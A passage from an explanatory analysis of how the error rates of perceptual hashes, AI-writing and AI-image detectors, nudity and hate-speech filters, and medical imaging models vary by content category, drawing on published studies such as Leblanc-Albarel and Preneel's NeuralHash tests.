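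Suppose a million photos consist of 100,000 bursts of ten, and the photos in a burst either all match or all fail to match. The error rate is still 1 per million photos, so the expected number of false matches is still 1. But now three falsely matching bursts are enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,500. With bursts of thirty, one is enough, and the chance is about 3%. Even a library of 20,000 photos in bursts of ten would have a chance of about 1.3 in a billion of reaching the threshold, which is over a thousand times the promised limit.

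| A million photos, 1 error per million | Chance of 30 or more false matches |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| Bursts of 10 that match together | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bursts of 30 that match together | 3.3 × 10⁻² |

Real cases would be less extreme, because most libraries are not made up of bursts and two nearly identical photos often get slightly different hashes. But Apple published no estimate of how strongly errors within a library are correlated, and the one-in-a-trillion figure depends far more on that correlation than on whether the error rate is 0.03 or 1 per million.

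### Faces and other pictures

In 2026 Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on separate kinds of picture, a test Lewis had found missing. They used one set of photographs without people, one of celebrities' faces, and four made by blurring the face photographs to different degrees, since blurred faces also occur in abuse images. Each set had 202,599 pictures. Within each set they looked for pictures with identical hashes, then inspected these to separate true duplicates from natural collisions, in which visibly different pictures have the same hash. They counted doubtful cases as duplicates, which favours NeuralHash.

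They ran the test on a version from an iPhone, then on a newer version that Apple began putting on Macs around the end of 2023.

| Kind of picture | Collisions, iPhone version | Collisions, newer Mac version |
|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | 12 | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 50 |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 6 | 90 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | over 500 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | over 1,000 |

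The difference between the first two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. If pictures without people collided as often as faces, the probability of finding no collisions among them would be about 6 in a million. The two versions have the same counts on pictures without people and on ordinary faces, but the newer one has about four times as many collisions on heavily blurred faces, so a tester who used only the first two categories would have missed the change.

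The rate of missed matches also varied with the kind of picture. The face set contained at least 4,629 pictures that duplicated or closely resembled another, and NeuralHash gave matching hashes in only 1,559 cases, a false negative rate of about 65%. On heavily blurred faces the rate was 47%. The blurred set therefore had both the most false matches and the lowest rate of missed matches, as would be expected if the matching threshold were looser for blurred faces alone. These rates count only identical hashes as matches. Apple's documents indicate that its system would also have accepted nearly identical hashes, which would have lowered the false negative rates and raised the number of false matches.

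The matcher makes more mistakes on faces even though it does not classify content, possibly because the bits of its hashes are less evenly balanced on faces. If each of the 96 bits were a fair coin toss, independent of the others, one would have to hash about 280 trillion pictures before expecting a collision. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested whether the bits were balanced and independent, using 30,000 pictures of each kind. On pictures without people, each bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces 61 did.

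Lopsided bits make agreement more likely. If bit *i* is 1 in a fraction *p*ᵢ of the pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)². That is 50% for an even bit, but 68% for a bit that is 1 in 80% of faces. If the bits are independent, the chance that two pictures agree on all 96 is the product

P(same hash) = (*p*₁² + (1 − *p*₁)²) × … × (*p*₉₆² + (1 − *p*₉₆)²)

For faces, accounting for lopsided bits lowers the expected number of pictures before the first collision from 280 trillion to about 12 trillion. The first collision came after about 70,000, so they explain only a small part of the problem.

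The rest comes from bits that vary together. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, any two would agree about half the time. On pictures without people, only 0.2% of pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 14% on faces and 48% on heavily blurred faces. When bits repeat one another's information, 96 of them produce as many collisions as far fewer independent bits would. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that NeuralHash produces as many collisions on faces as an ideal hash of about 31 bits, and as many on heavily blurred faces as one of 26 bits.

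Another matcher shows a similar pattern on real abuse images. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, examined Facebook's PDQ on 225,887 images that Australian police had classified as child exploitation material, about 322,000 lawful pornographic images and about 596,000 general photographs. They plotted the average value of each bit in the hash, which should be close to one half. The plot had peaks, particularly for the police images, and was smoother when they pooled the three collections. They suggested that certain features recur within a genre, as a head and shoulders against a flat background do in passport photos. They did not count false matches by genre, so the study is evidence for the mechanism but does not show how large its effect is. It does show that pooling collections can make a hash's bits look more balanced than they are on any one kind of picture.

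### Pairs, lists and mixed collections

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report false positive rates per picture of 0.01% for faces and 0.29% for heavily blurred ones. As with PhotoDNA, such rates grow with the size of the set, so they cannot be compared with Apple's. They project that the rate for faces would reach 5.5% in a set of 100 million pictures. The 12 collisions among faces amount to a rate of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pair, or one in 1.7 billion.

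For comparison, Brad Dwyer, co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, had earlier hashed the 1,431,168 pictures in ImageNet, a research collection that covers thousands of kinds of object (*neuralhash collisions*, 2021). Excluding exact duplicates, he found 595 collisions, nearly all between versions of the same picture. Only two were between different pictures, one matching a nail with a ski and the other a hatchet with a nematode worm. Dwyer gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but he had counted each pair twice. There are about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, so the rate is about 2 × 10⁻¹², or one in 500 billion.

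Pairs of faces therefore collided about 300 times as often as pairs of ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet rate is based on only two false matches and could easily be three times higher or lower, but no plausible correction removes the gap. NeuralHash did much worse on faces, whereas Dwyer had guessed that it might do even better on the images it was meant for. He guessed this partly because both of his false matches had plain backgrounds, which he didn't expect abuse images to have.

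A test on a large mixed collection can miss this. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million Flickr photos with 50 others chosen at random. The hashes of two unrelated photos should differ in half their bits on average, and with NeuralHash they differed in 49.7%. In about 50 million comparisons, the closest pair still differed in 5 of the 96 bits. That is a good result, but the test would probably have found no identical hashes even if every comparison had been between two celebrity portraits, because the expected number would have been only 0.03. They describe their analysis as largely independent of content, and write that researchers could better document which types of image cause trouble for which algorithm.

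In use, a matcher compares each photo with every entry on a list, so the error rate per photo is roughly the rate per pair multiplied by the length of the list. At the ImageNet rate, checking 100 million photos against a list of about 15,000 entries would produce three false matches, the same number as Apple found. Dwyer thought his result was in the right range for any list of under a million entries. That is generous, since a list of a million would produce about 200 false matches.

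At the rate for faces, a list of only 1,700 similar portraits would bring the error rate to 1 per million, which Apple took as its worst case. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions a figure of 300,000 images for the list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation. If all of those images resembled celebrity portraits, the error rate on a portrait would be about 175 per million.

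The images on the list do not all resemble celebrity portraits, so the composition of the list matters as much as that of the photos. Suppose portraits make up a tenth of users' photos and a tenth of the list. Then only one comparison in a hundred is between two portraits. If other comparisons almost never produce a false match, the overall rate per pair will be about a hundredth of the rate between portraits. An ordinary classifier's errors on a category are diluted only by the category's share of the test, while a matcher's are diluted by its share of the photos and again by its share of the list.

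Apple's result also gives a rough check on the rate for faces. If 10 million of its 100 million photographs and 10,000 entries on the list had been as alike as the celebrity portraits, Apple should have found about 58 false matches instead of 3. People often photograph each other, so 10 million pictures of faces is a plausible figure. Either such portraits were rare on the list, or everyday pictures of faces vary much more than publicity photos do.

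### PhotoDNA and the figure of 1 in 50 billion

PhotoDNA, which doesn't use a neural network, describes a picture by 144 numbers and counts two pictures as a match if the distance between their numbers is below a threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no false matches among pictures without people, but some among pictures of faces. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold, so they used two values from earlier research.

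| Threshold | False matches among faces | Rate per pair | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 1 in 20.5 billion | 24% |
| 175 | 32 | 1 in 640 million | 18% |

Raising the threshold by a sixth multiplied the false matches by 32 and recovered only a quarter of the missed duplicates. The factor of 32 is very uncertain because the lower threshold produced only one false match.

Steinebach had earlier found no false matches at these thresholds and recommended them as a good compromise. His findings are consistent with Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's result, although they present it as contradicting such findings. Steinebach's larger test compared 600 pictures with a varied collection of 160,000, about 96 million comparisons in all. Even at the rate for faces with a threshold of 175, we would expect only 0.15 false matches in a test of that size. He warned that his experiments were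 minimal compared with practical use, where a service might check billions of images a day against a longer list, and that the threshold might have to be lower.

His results also include a small comparison by content. One test set was 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 225, which is looser than he recommends, 0.3% of them matched a different photo. The varied collection involved almost fifty times as many comparisons, but its closest pair of different photos was 221 apart, just inside that threshold, and those two seemed to come from one series. He concluded that photos from a series can collide. That makes Lewis's worry about bursts more plausible, although she was writing about a different hash.

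None of these measurements explains the estimate of 1 in 50 billion that the European Commission repeats. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to testimony that Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave to the US Congress in 2019, and found no explanation there of how it was obtained. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had included the same number in the design requirement they set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The number was therefore a target first, and nobody has published a test showing that PhotoDNA meets it. To support the claim at the 95% level, a test would need about 150 billion harmless images without a single error.

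Steinebach reports an even lower false positive rate, below 1 in a trillion, from a study he attributes to NCMEC. He suspects the figure combines measurement with mathematical assumptions.

### How far the results for faces carry over

When outsiders first extracted NeuralHash in 2021, Apple said that the extracted version was not the one it meant to use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. The dispute over versions matters much less now, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to Apple before publication and Apple reproduced all of them.

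A better defence is that a single false match raises no alert. Forsyth, a computer-vision professor, makes this point in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021), an assessment that Apple published, and adds that the threshold makes false alerts extremely rare. The table of expected matches supports this even at a pessimistic error rate of 175 false matches per million photos, the figure for a list of 300,000 portraits. At that rate, someone with 10,000 portraits would expect fewer than two false matches, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 30 would be about 1 in 10²⁶. A school photographer with 100,000 portraits would expect 17 or 18, and the chance would be about 1 in 250. So if errors are independent, the threshold protects nearly everyone, but it gives the least protection to people with large libraries of one difficult kind of picture. Forsyth had seen Apple's experimental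 material, but his assessment gives no error rates for separate kinds of picture.

Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on a small copy of each matched photo, and then have a person look at the copies that still matched. How much the second hash would help depends on whether it errs on the same pictures as NeuralHash. If each hash errs on one portrait in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both err on one in 100 million. But if both err because portraits are alike, the second hash would remove far fewer false matches. Apple published no figures on how often the two hashes err on the same picture. Human review would probably stop almost any false report to the authorities, since the reviewer would see an innocent portrait. It would protect privacy less, because a stranger would already have looked at someone's private photos.

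The celebrity photographs are the weakest part of the evidence. They are mostly frontal portraits with little variety in setting, and more than 70% of them show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that this could affect the collision rates. The lack of variety also makes it hard to tell why the portraits collide more often, because the pictures without people both lack faces and vary much more in composition. A set of scanned receipts, or of white plates photographed from above, might collide as often as the portraits. The experiment establishes that NeuralHash's error rate depends heavily on the kind of picture, but not what the rate would be for snapshots of children at a birthday party.

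Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also had no real abuse images to test. They accept that error rates on such images may be somewhat lower, but argue that the difference would be too small to close the gap between their results and the official claims. They cite as support Meta's reported error rate of 0.12%, which they say is in line with their own estimates. The two aren't comparable, because Meta's figure is based on successful appeals and has a different denominator.

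The missing experiment would match ordinary family photographs, sorted by what they show, against a real list and report the list's length. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to such material to help with an independent evaluation, but none had agreed by the time the paper was submitted.

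## Tests that report results by genre, subject or scene

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's comparison of faces with other pictures is a controlled test, in which the tester runs one classifier with fixed settings on several kinds of content and counts the errors on each. If the samples are large enough, a gap in error rates between two kinds reflects a real difference in how the classifier handles them. But the tester decides how many items of each kind to include, so the test doesn't measure how common each kind is in use.

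### AI-writing detectors by genre

Turnitin measured false positives on academic writing from before ChatGPT, and the same method works for any genre. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For every passage, four language models each wrote a counterpart of similar length and content. Three of the detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, are commercial. The fourth detector is free, is based on a model called RoBERTa, and was trained on the output of GPT-2, an early language model.

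| Detector | Lowest false positive rate by genre | Highest | Average, weighted by passages | One threshold of 0.5 for all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% (blogs, novels, résumés) | 0.75% (restaurant reviews) | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0% (résumés) | 2.4% (Amazon reviews) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0% (blogs) | 2.2% (restaurant reviews) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | 31% (Amazon reviews) | 78% (news) | 57% | 95% |

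Jabarian and Imas calculated the genre rates using a separate threshold for each genre, the one that best separated its human passages from its AI passages. For Originality.ai the threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With these thresholds it missed at most 4.5% of any model's passages in any genre. With a single threshold of 0.5 it missed 16% of all the passages by GPT-4.1 and 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Novels probably account for most of the Claude passages it missed, since its scores for Claude's novels averaged only 0.42 higher than its scores for human novels, while the gap for résumés was 0.98. An editor who doesn't sort texts by genre before checking them has to use one threshold for all of them, and would see much larger differences between genres than there are with tailored thresholds.

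GPTZero's genre rates are a better guide, because its false positive rate is 0.71% at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9. Pangram made no false positives at a threshold of 0.5, so its rate in this test was zero in every genre. That result is certain only for the passages tested, since a detector with a true rate of about 3% could still make no errors on a hundred restaurant reviews.

The genres in this collection also differ in length. The Amazon reviews average 80 words and the novel excerpts 967, so either length or genre could explain why classifiers make more errors on reviews. In a 2026 test, the research group Epoch AI removed this difference by using passages of about 500 words. It collected 495 human passages by 99 authors, a third each from blogs, fiction and science. Three language models then wrote 297 passages imitating those authors' styles, and another 297 when asked only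 for a piece on the same topic. Epoch AI ran all three commercial detectors at their default settings.

| | Overall | Blogs | Fiction | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged by Originality.ai | 4% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Imitations missed by Originality.ai | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |
| Imitations missed by GPTZero | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Imitations missed by Pangram | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

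Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. On AI text from a bare request, no detector missed more than about 1% in any genre, so the overall miss rate was close to the rate for each of the three genres. Miss rates differed noticeably by genre only when the models imitated an author. Within a genre, the rate also depended on which model wrote the text. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini, but only 4 of 33 by Claude. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled a passage part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

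Originality.ai wrongly flagged human writing most often in fiction and missed AI writing least often in fiction, as one would expect if it gave higher scores to all fiction. Its overall false positive rate was 4% because fiction made up a third of the sample, and would be about 1% if fiction were rare. The 10% rate for fiction is also less certain than 165 passages would suggest, because each author contributed five passages and a few authors with an unusual style could account for many of the 16 false flags.

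The two tests produced different results for fiction. Jabarian and Imas found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.25% of excerpts from novels published before 2000, even with a very low threshold. Epoch AI later found that, at its default setting, the detector wrongly flagged 10% of short fiction by authors with work available online. The detector may also have changed between the tests. An error rate for fiction in one test therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even for the same product.

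### Length and type of website

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much online text AI now writes. They first measured how often two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, wrongly flag web pages that predate capable language models. They used 1.34 million English pages collected between 2019 and 2021 and kept each detector's threshold fixed. Open Pangram is a freely available relative of the commercial detector Pangram. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

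| Kind of page | Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,336,683 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 829,996 | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 19,931 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 15,849 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 270,147 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 338,865 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 727,671 | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The samples are too large for chance to explain these gaps. The gaps are moderate for most kinds of page, and Binoculars' rates on .com, .org and miscellaneous sites are all within 0.3 points of the average. The largest gap is missing from the table because Visokay and colleagues left out pages that mix English with another language. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of those pages, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars. Elsewhere they mention 1.77 million old English-language pages scored by both detectors, which suggests that they left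 out about 430,000 bilingual ones. Including these would more than double Open Pangram's overall rate, from 4.5% to about 10%.

Binoculars' trouble with short pages has a statistical explanation. Many detectors average a score over a text's tokens (words or pieces of words), and an average over fewer tokens varies more. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates the effect for a detector whose average score on human text doesn't change with length. If the detector's threshold gives 1% false positives on long texts, it is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. In texts a quarter as long, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the false positive rate rises to 12.2%.

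Real detectors follow this rule only roughly. With a threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens, the rule predicts a false positive rate of 36% at 10 tokens, but Binoculars reached 29%. A simpler detector, which uses the likelihood of the words under a single model, fell to 1% because its average score on human text shifts as texts get shorter. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false positive rate back to 5% on average in all 18 combinations of detector and length. Even then, none of the three detectors caught as many as 80% of the AI texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

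Error rates for very short passages can also come from small samples. Jabarian and Imas report that GPTZero missed 44% of the news passages of under 50 words written by Claude Opus 4. All their rates for short news are multiples of one ninth, so the 44% is probably four misses out of nine passages.

### AI-made images and songs

Detectors of AI-made images are an example where results for different categories are close together. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million images, some real and some made by 42 AI generators. They made each AI image from a description of a real one so that the two sets would show similar things. On a hard subset with 60,000 real images, they compared results by type of content and by generator, averaged over 16 detectors.

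Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detectors' average AUC depended far more on the generator than on the type of content, varying by about 0.31 between generators and only 0.05 between types of content.

But a similar AUC does not guarantee similar error rates. Suppose a detector gives real landscapes an average score of 0 and AI-made landscapes 3, while it gives real portraits 1 and AI-made portraits 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is about 0.98 for both types. With a threshold of 2, the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of the real landscapes and 16% of the real portraits.

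Gushchin and colleagues found a similar discrepancy with faces. At a fixed threshold, the detectors produced fewer false positives on real images with more faces, while the miss rate stayed the same or rose and the AUC hardly changed. Gushchin's team had removed collages, cluttered scenes, images with plain artificial backgrounds and images that were mostly text, so their images are more alike than those on a phone full of screenshots and receipts. Averaging over 16 detectors may also hide the weaknesses of individual ones.

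*Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found a much larger gap between types of picture, with an AUC of about 0.90 on art and 0.75 on photographs for every detector design it tried. It attributes the gap to content, on the grounds that clues in what a picture depicts are more reliable than traces in its pixels. That explanation holds only if the same generators made both the art and the photographs. Given how much generators mattered in REALIS, using different ones for each could easily produce a gap of 0.15.

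For the same reason, a test of music detectors needs a similar mix of genres among its AI and human tracks. If most of the AI tracks are pop and most of the human ones are folk, a detector can do well just by recognising pop. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) therefore had the music generators match the style of human recordings in *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark of 361,166 tracks.

The gap between a song detector's overall results and its results for a particular language can depend on whether it analyses sound or lyrics. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on songs in nine languages, covering the six most-streamed genres in each. A detector that analysed the sound had an average recall of 97.4%, ranging from 94.4% for Arabic songs to 98.8% for Portuguese ones, so the average was a good guide to every language. Another detector,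 which transcribed the lyrics with speech-recognition software and judged the words, had an average recall of 90.7%, but its recall ranged from 77.0% for Japanese songs to 96.5% for French ones.

Frohmann and colleagues trained the detector on about the same small number of songs in each language, so rarity in its own training data cannot explain the Japanese result. Part of the problem is transcription. When a similar detector received the correct written lyrics, its recall was 85.9% for Japanese and 91.3% for English. Using transcripts instead lowered recall by about nine points in Japanese and less than one in English. Either stage of a two-stage system can therefore make it weak on a particular category. The sound-based detector's even results may not hold for other generators, because Suno produced all the AI songs in this comparison and detectors of this type often fail on generators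 that were not in their training data.

### Nudity filters

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters that researchers have used to keep explicit, or "not safe for work" (NSFW), pictures out of datasets and image generators. They ran each filter on three sets of harmless pictures: one without people, one from COCO (a standard research collection of everyday scenes), and one gathered automatically from the web. Each filter's threshold stayed the same across all three sets.

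| Harmless pictures | Number | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 11,685 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| People, COCO | 11,628 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| People, web | 11,106 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Women, web | 4,037 | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men, web | 7,069 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Children under 15, web | 745 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |

(The first figure for NSFW-CNN follows from its 10 false flags. The paper prints 0.397%, which doesn't match that count.)

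CLIP-classifier flagged one of the 11,685 pictures without people and 834 of the web pictures with people. Pooling all three sets would give it a false positive rate of about 3%, which is far from its rate on every set except COCO. Pictures with women make up 36% of the web set and about nine-tenths of its false flags. Leu and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influenced the result and found that this filter responded mainly to women's faces, even when a man beside the woman was wearing less. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera.

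The same filter wrongly flagged 18.5% of the web pictures of women but 5.1% of those in COCO. As with fiction, the error rate for one category can differ between datasets. The web pictures probably include more advertising and fashion, and everyday snapshots could have a different rate again.

Each filter also has its own weak spots. CLIP-distance compares a picture with 17 undisclosed sexual concepts and flags it if it is close enough to any of them. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, while neither of the other filters flagged any picture that showed only food. It also had the highest error rate on pictures of children, at 9.1%. Many of the children that the three filters flagged were babies without clothes or in nappies. The 9.1% is the closest measured figure to the invented 12% for newborn photos in the earlier example, but it covers everyone up to the age of 14,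 and the rate for babies alone could be considerably higher.

The labels in this audit describe people's gender, skin tone and age, but not their clothing or the setting. The audit therefore gives no separate rates for swimwear, medical pictures or paintings, which critics of such filters usually raise. Leu and colleagues discuss the removal of artists' work from social media as a likely consequence of the errors on women, but they did not measure it. They tested no explicit pictures, partly for ethical reasons, so the miss rates are unknown. CLIP-classifier might look better than NSFW-CNN on men's pictures, or worse on women's, only because of where its threshold is set.

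### Hate speech and other harmful text

Topic labels are often too coarse for text filters, because the same words can be an attack in one sentence and harmless in another. HateCheck, a set of tests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, scores hate-speech filters on 29 types of case. Some are hateful, such as threats and hate expressed without slurs. Others are harmless but look hateful, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. A filter that merely reacts to slurs would do well on overt abuse but fail on reclaimed slurs, and its scores for each type would show why. Because the cases are short and written for the test, a 30% error rate on one type means the filter has a specific weakness, but it doesn't measure how often users will run into it.

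Developers can use the same idea in training. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which describes a free filter for harmful text and images, mentions template sentences that call something selfish or foolish, which is hateful if the subject is a demographic group but harmless if it is an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 such artificial examples to the training data for an earlier version of the filter raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

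Those scores, and the document's results by topic, are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the filter's precision averaged over all levels of recall. For text, the scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with hate at 0.790 and self-harm at 0.841. Like precision, this score depends on the base rate, so a rare kind of harm can score lower than a common one even when the filter's false positive and false negative rates are the same for both. The document gives neither base rates nor sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the filter is much worse at detecting threats than sexual content or whether threats were just rarer in the test data.

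The topic scores also measure something different from the genre rates for AI-writing detectors. This filter gives every text a separate score for each of thirteen types of harm, and the result for each topic covers only the matching score. The filter still flags a threatening message that scores low for threats if it scores high for harassment. The results by topic therefore don't show what share of threatening messages the filter misses entirely.

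### Hidden groups in medical images

The best-known example of a good average concealing a dangerous weakness comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs and other disease in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

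| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Missed when half of the other X-rays are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 6% |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 1% |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 15% |

The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain as well as the collapsed lung, since drains are easy to see and most of the positive examples had one. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are in little danger. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. A hospital that used it to find new cases would be examining almost entirely patients without drains, so the rate in the last row would apply, not the average.

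This is hidden stratification in the strict sense, because the groups existed in the data but no label recorded them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found milder cases elsewhere. A model for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of 81 fractures of one type and 90.0% of 38 subtle ones. It caught all 192 moderately displaced fractures, which are easier to see.

Another model sorted X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal, with an AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for images of worn joints. Images with implants made up only 11% of the abnormal images, so a rare category can also be the easiest. The result for worn joints is harder to interpret because only 60% of those images were originally labeled abnormal. This harmed the training, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

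One of the experiments measures how much of the variation between categories is noise. The researchers used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in which each of 20 broad classes contains five narrower ones. Within a broad class, accuracy on the worst of the five could be more than 30 points below the average. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random and repeated the calculation, the variance between the five groups fell by 66% on average. So about a third of the variance would have appeared between random groups, and the rest reflects what the pictures show.

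They also tested the effect of rarity directly by removing three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

More recent work uses software to find the groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays, where its accuracy was 87%. Accuracy differed little by sex (88% for men and 87% for women) or by view (87% for both frontal and side views). It differed more by age (91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for older ones). Across all the recorded groups, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. An automated search then divided the same X-rays into 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images, and accuracy in these ranged from 61%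 to 92%.

The most extreme group overstates the problem. The model wrongly flagged 98% of the normal hearts in this group, compared with 6% overall. But the search used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and the images in this one are alike mainly in that the model called them positive. Any collection of flagged images will have a very high false positive rate, whatever the images show. The group also contains an unusually large share of truly enlarged hearts (61%). It may be useful for finding the causes of errors, but it is not a content category like beach scenes or newborn photos, and no one could pick out its members without running the model first.

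The side views are more convincing evidence. Their overall accuracy matches that of the full test set, so an auditor who checked only that category would find nothing wrong. But the search split them mainly into three groups, with accuracies of 83%, 85% and 91%. Bissoto and colleagues could partly explain the 91% group, which contained more healthy patients and more men, but they could not fully determine from the records what set the three groups apart.

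## Whether the better classifier overall is also better in each category

The classifier with the lower overall error rate can have the higher error rate in a particular category. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, the nudity filter CLIP-distance flags about 2.3% of the harmless pictures in three pooled sets, while CLIP-classifier flags about 3.1%. On web pictures of children, CLIP-distance flags 9.1% and CLIP-classifier 1.2%. For other pairs, the overall rates may still show which classifier is better in a category, even when they are far from the rates there. A single pair can't show how often the overall order fails, so researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of classifiers at once.

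### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence in favour of overall figures comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on one collection of data, varying the design, the settings and the amount of training. They tested each model on items from that collection not used in training, and on a second collection with the same labels. They plotted each model as a dot, with accuracy on the original data along the bottom and accuracy on the new data up the side. If the dots lie on a rising line, the models rank in the same order on both collections.

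Both axes use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. R² measures the fit. It is the share of the variation in one accuracy explained by a straight line through the dots, and an R² of 1 means every dot is on the line. The experiments involved more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour programs to large neural networks.

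| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, collected again in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected again | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
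| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of these comparisons are between whole collections. The satellite result comes closer to comparing a collection with one category within it, because it counts only the region where a model does worst. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, tested a category directly. They narrowed ImageNet-V2 to its pictures of dogs, and a model's accuracy on these still closely tracked its overall accuracy on ImageNet. As they point out, two models with the same overall accuracy could have differed greatly on dogs.

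Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals in which models detect tumours. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals were between about 50% (the same as guessing) and 95% accurate at a new one. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images, where R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

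A high R² is also a weaker guide to how two close competitors will rank than to how models of widely varying accuracy will. Suppose both accuracies are normally distributed on the probit scale and R² is 0.99. If two models are one standard deviation apart on the original data, the better one will almost certainly be better on the new data too. If they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, it will be better only about 76% of the time, or about 58% if R² is 0.88. Two commercial filters are probably much closer in accuracy than a nearest-neighbour program and a large neural network are.

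### Predicting rank and predicting level

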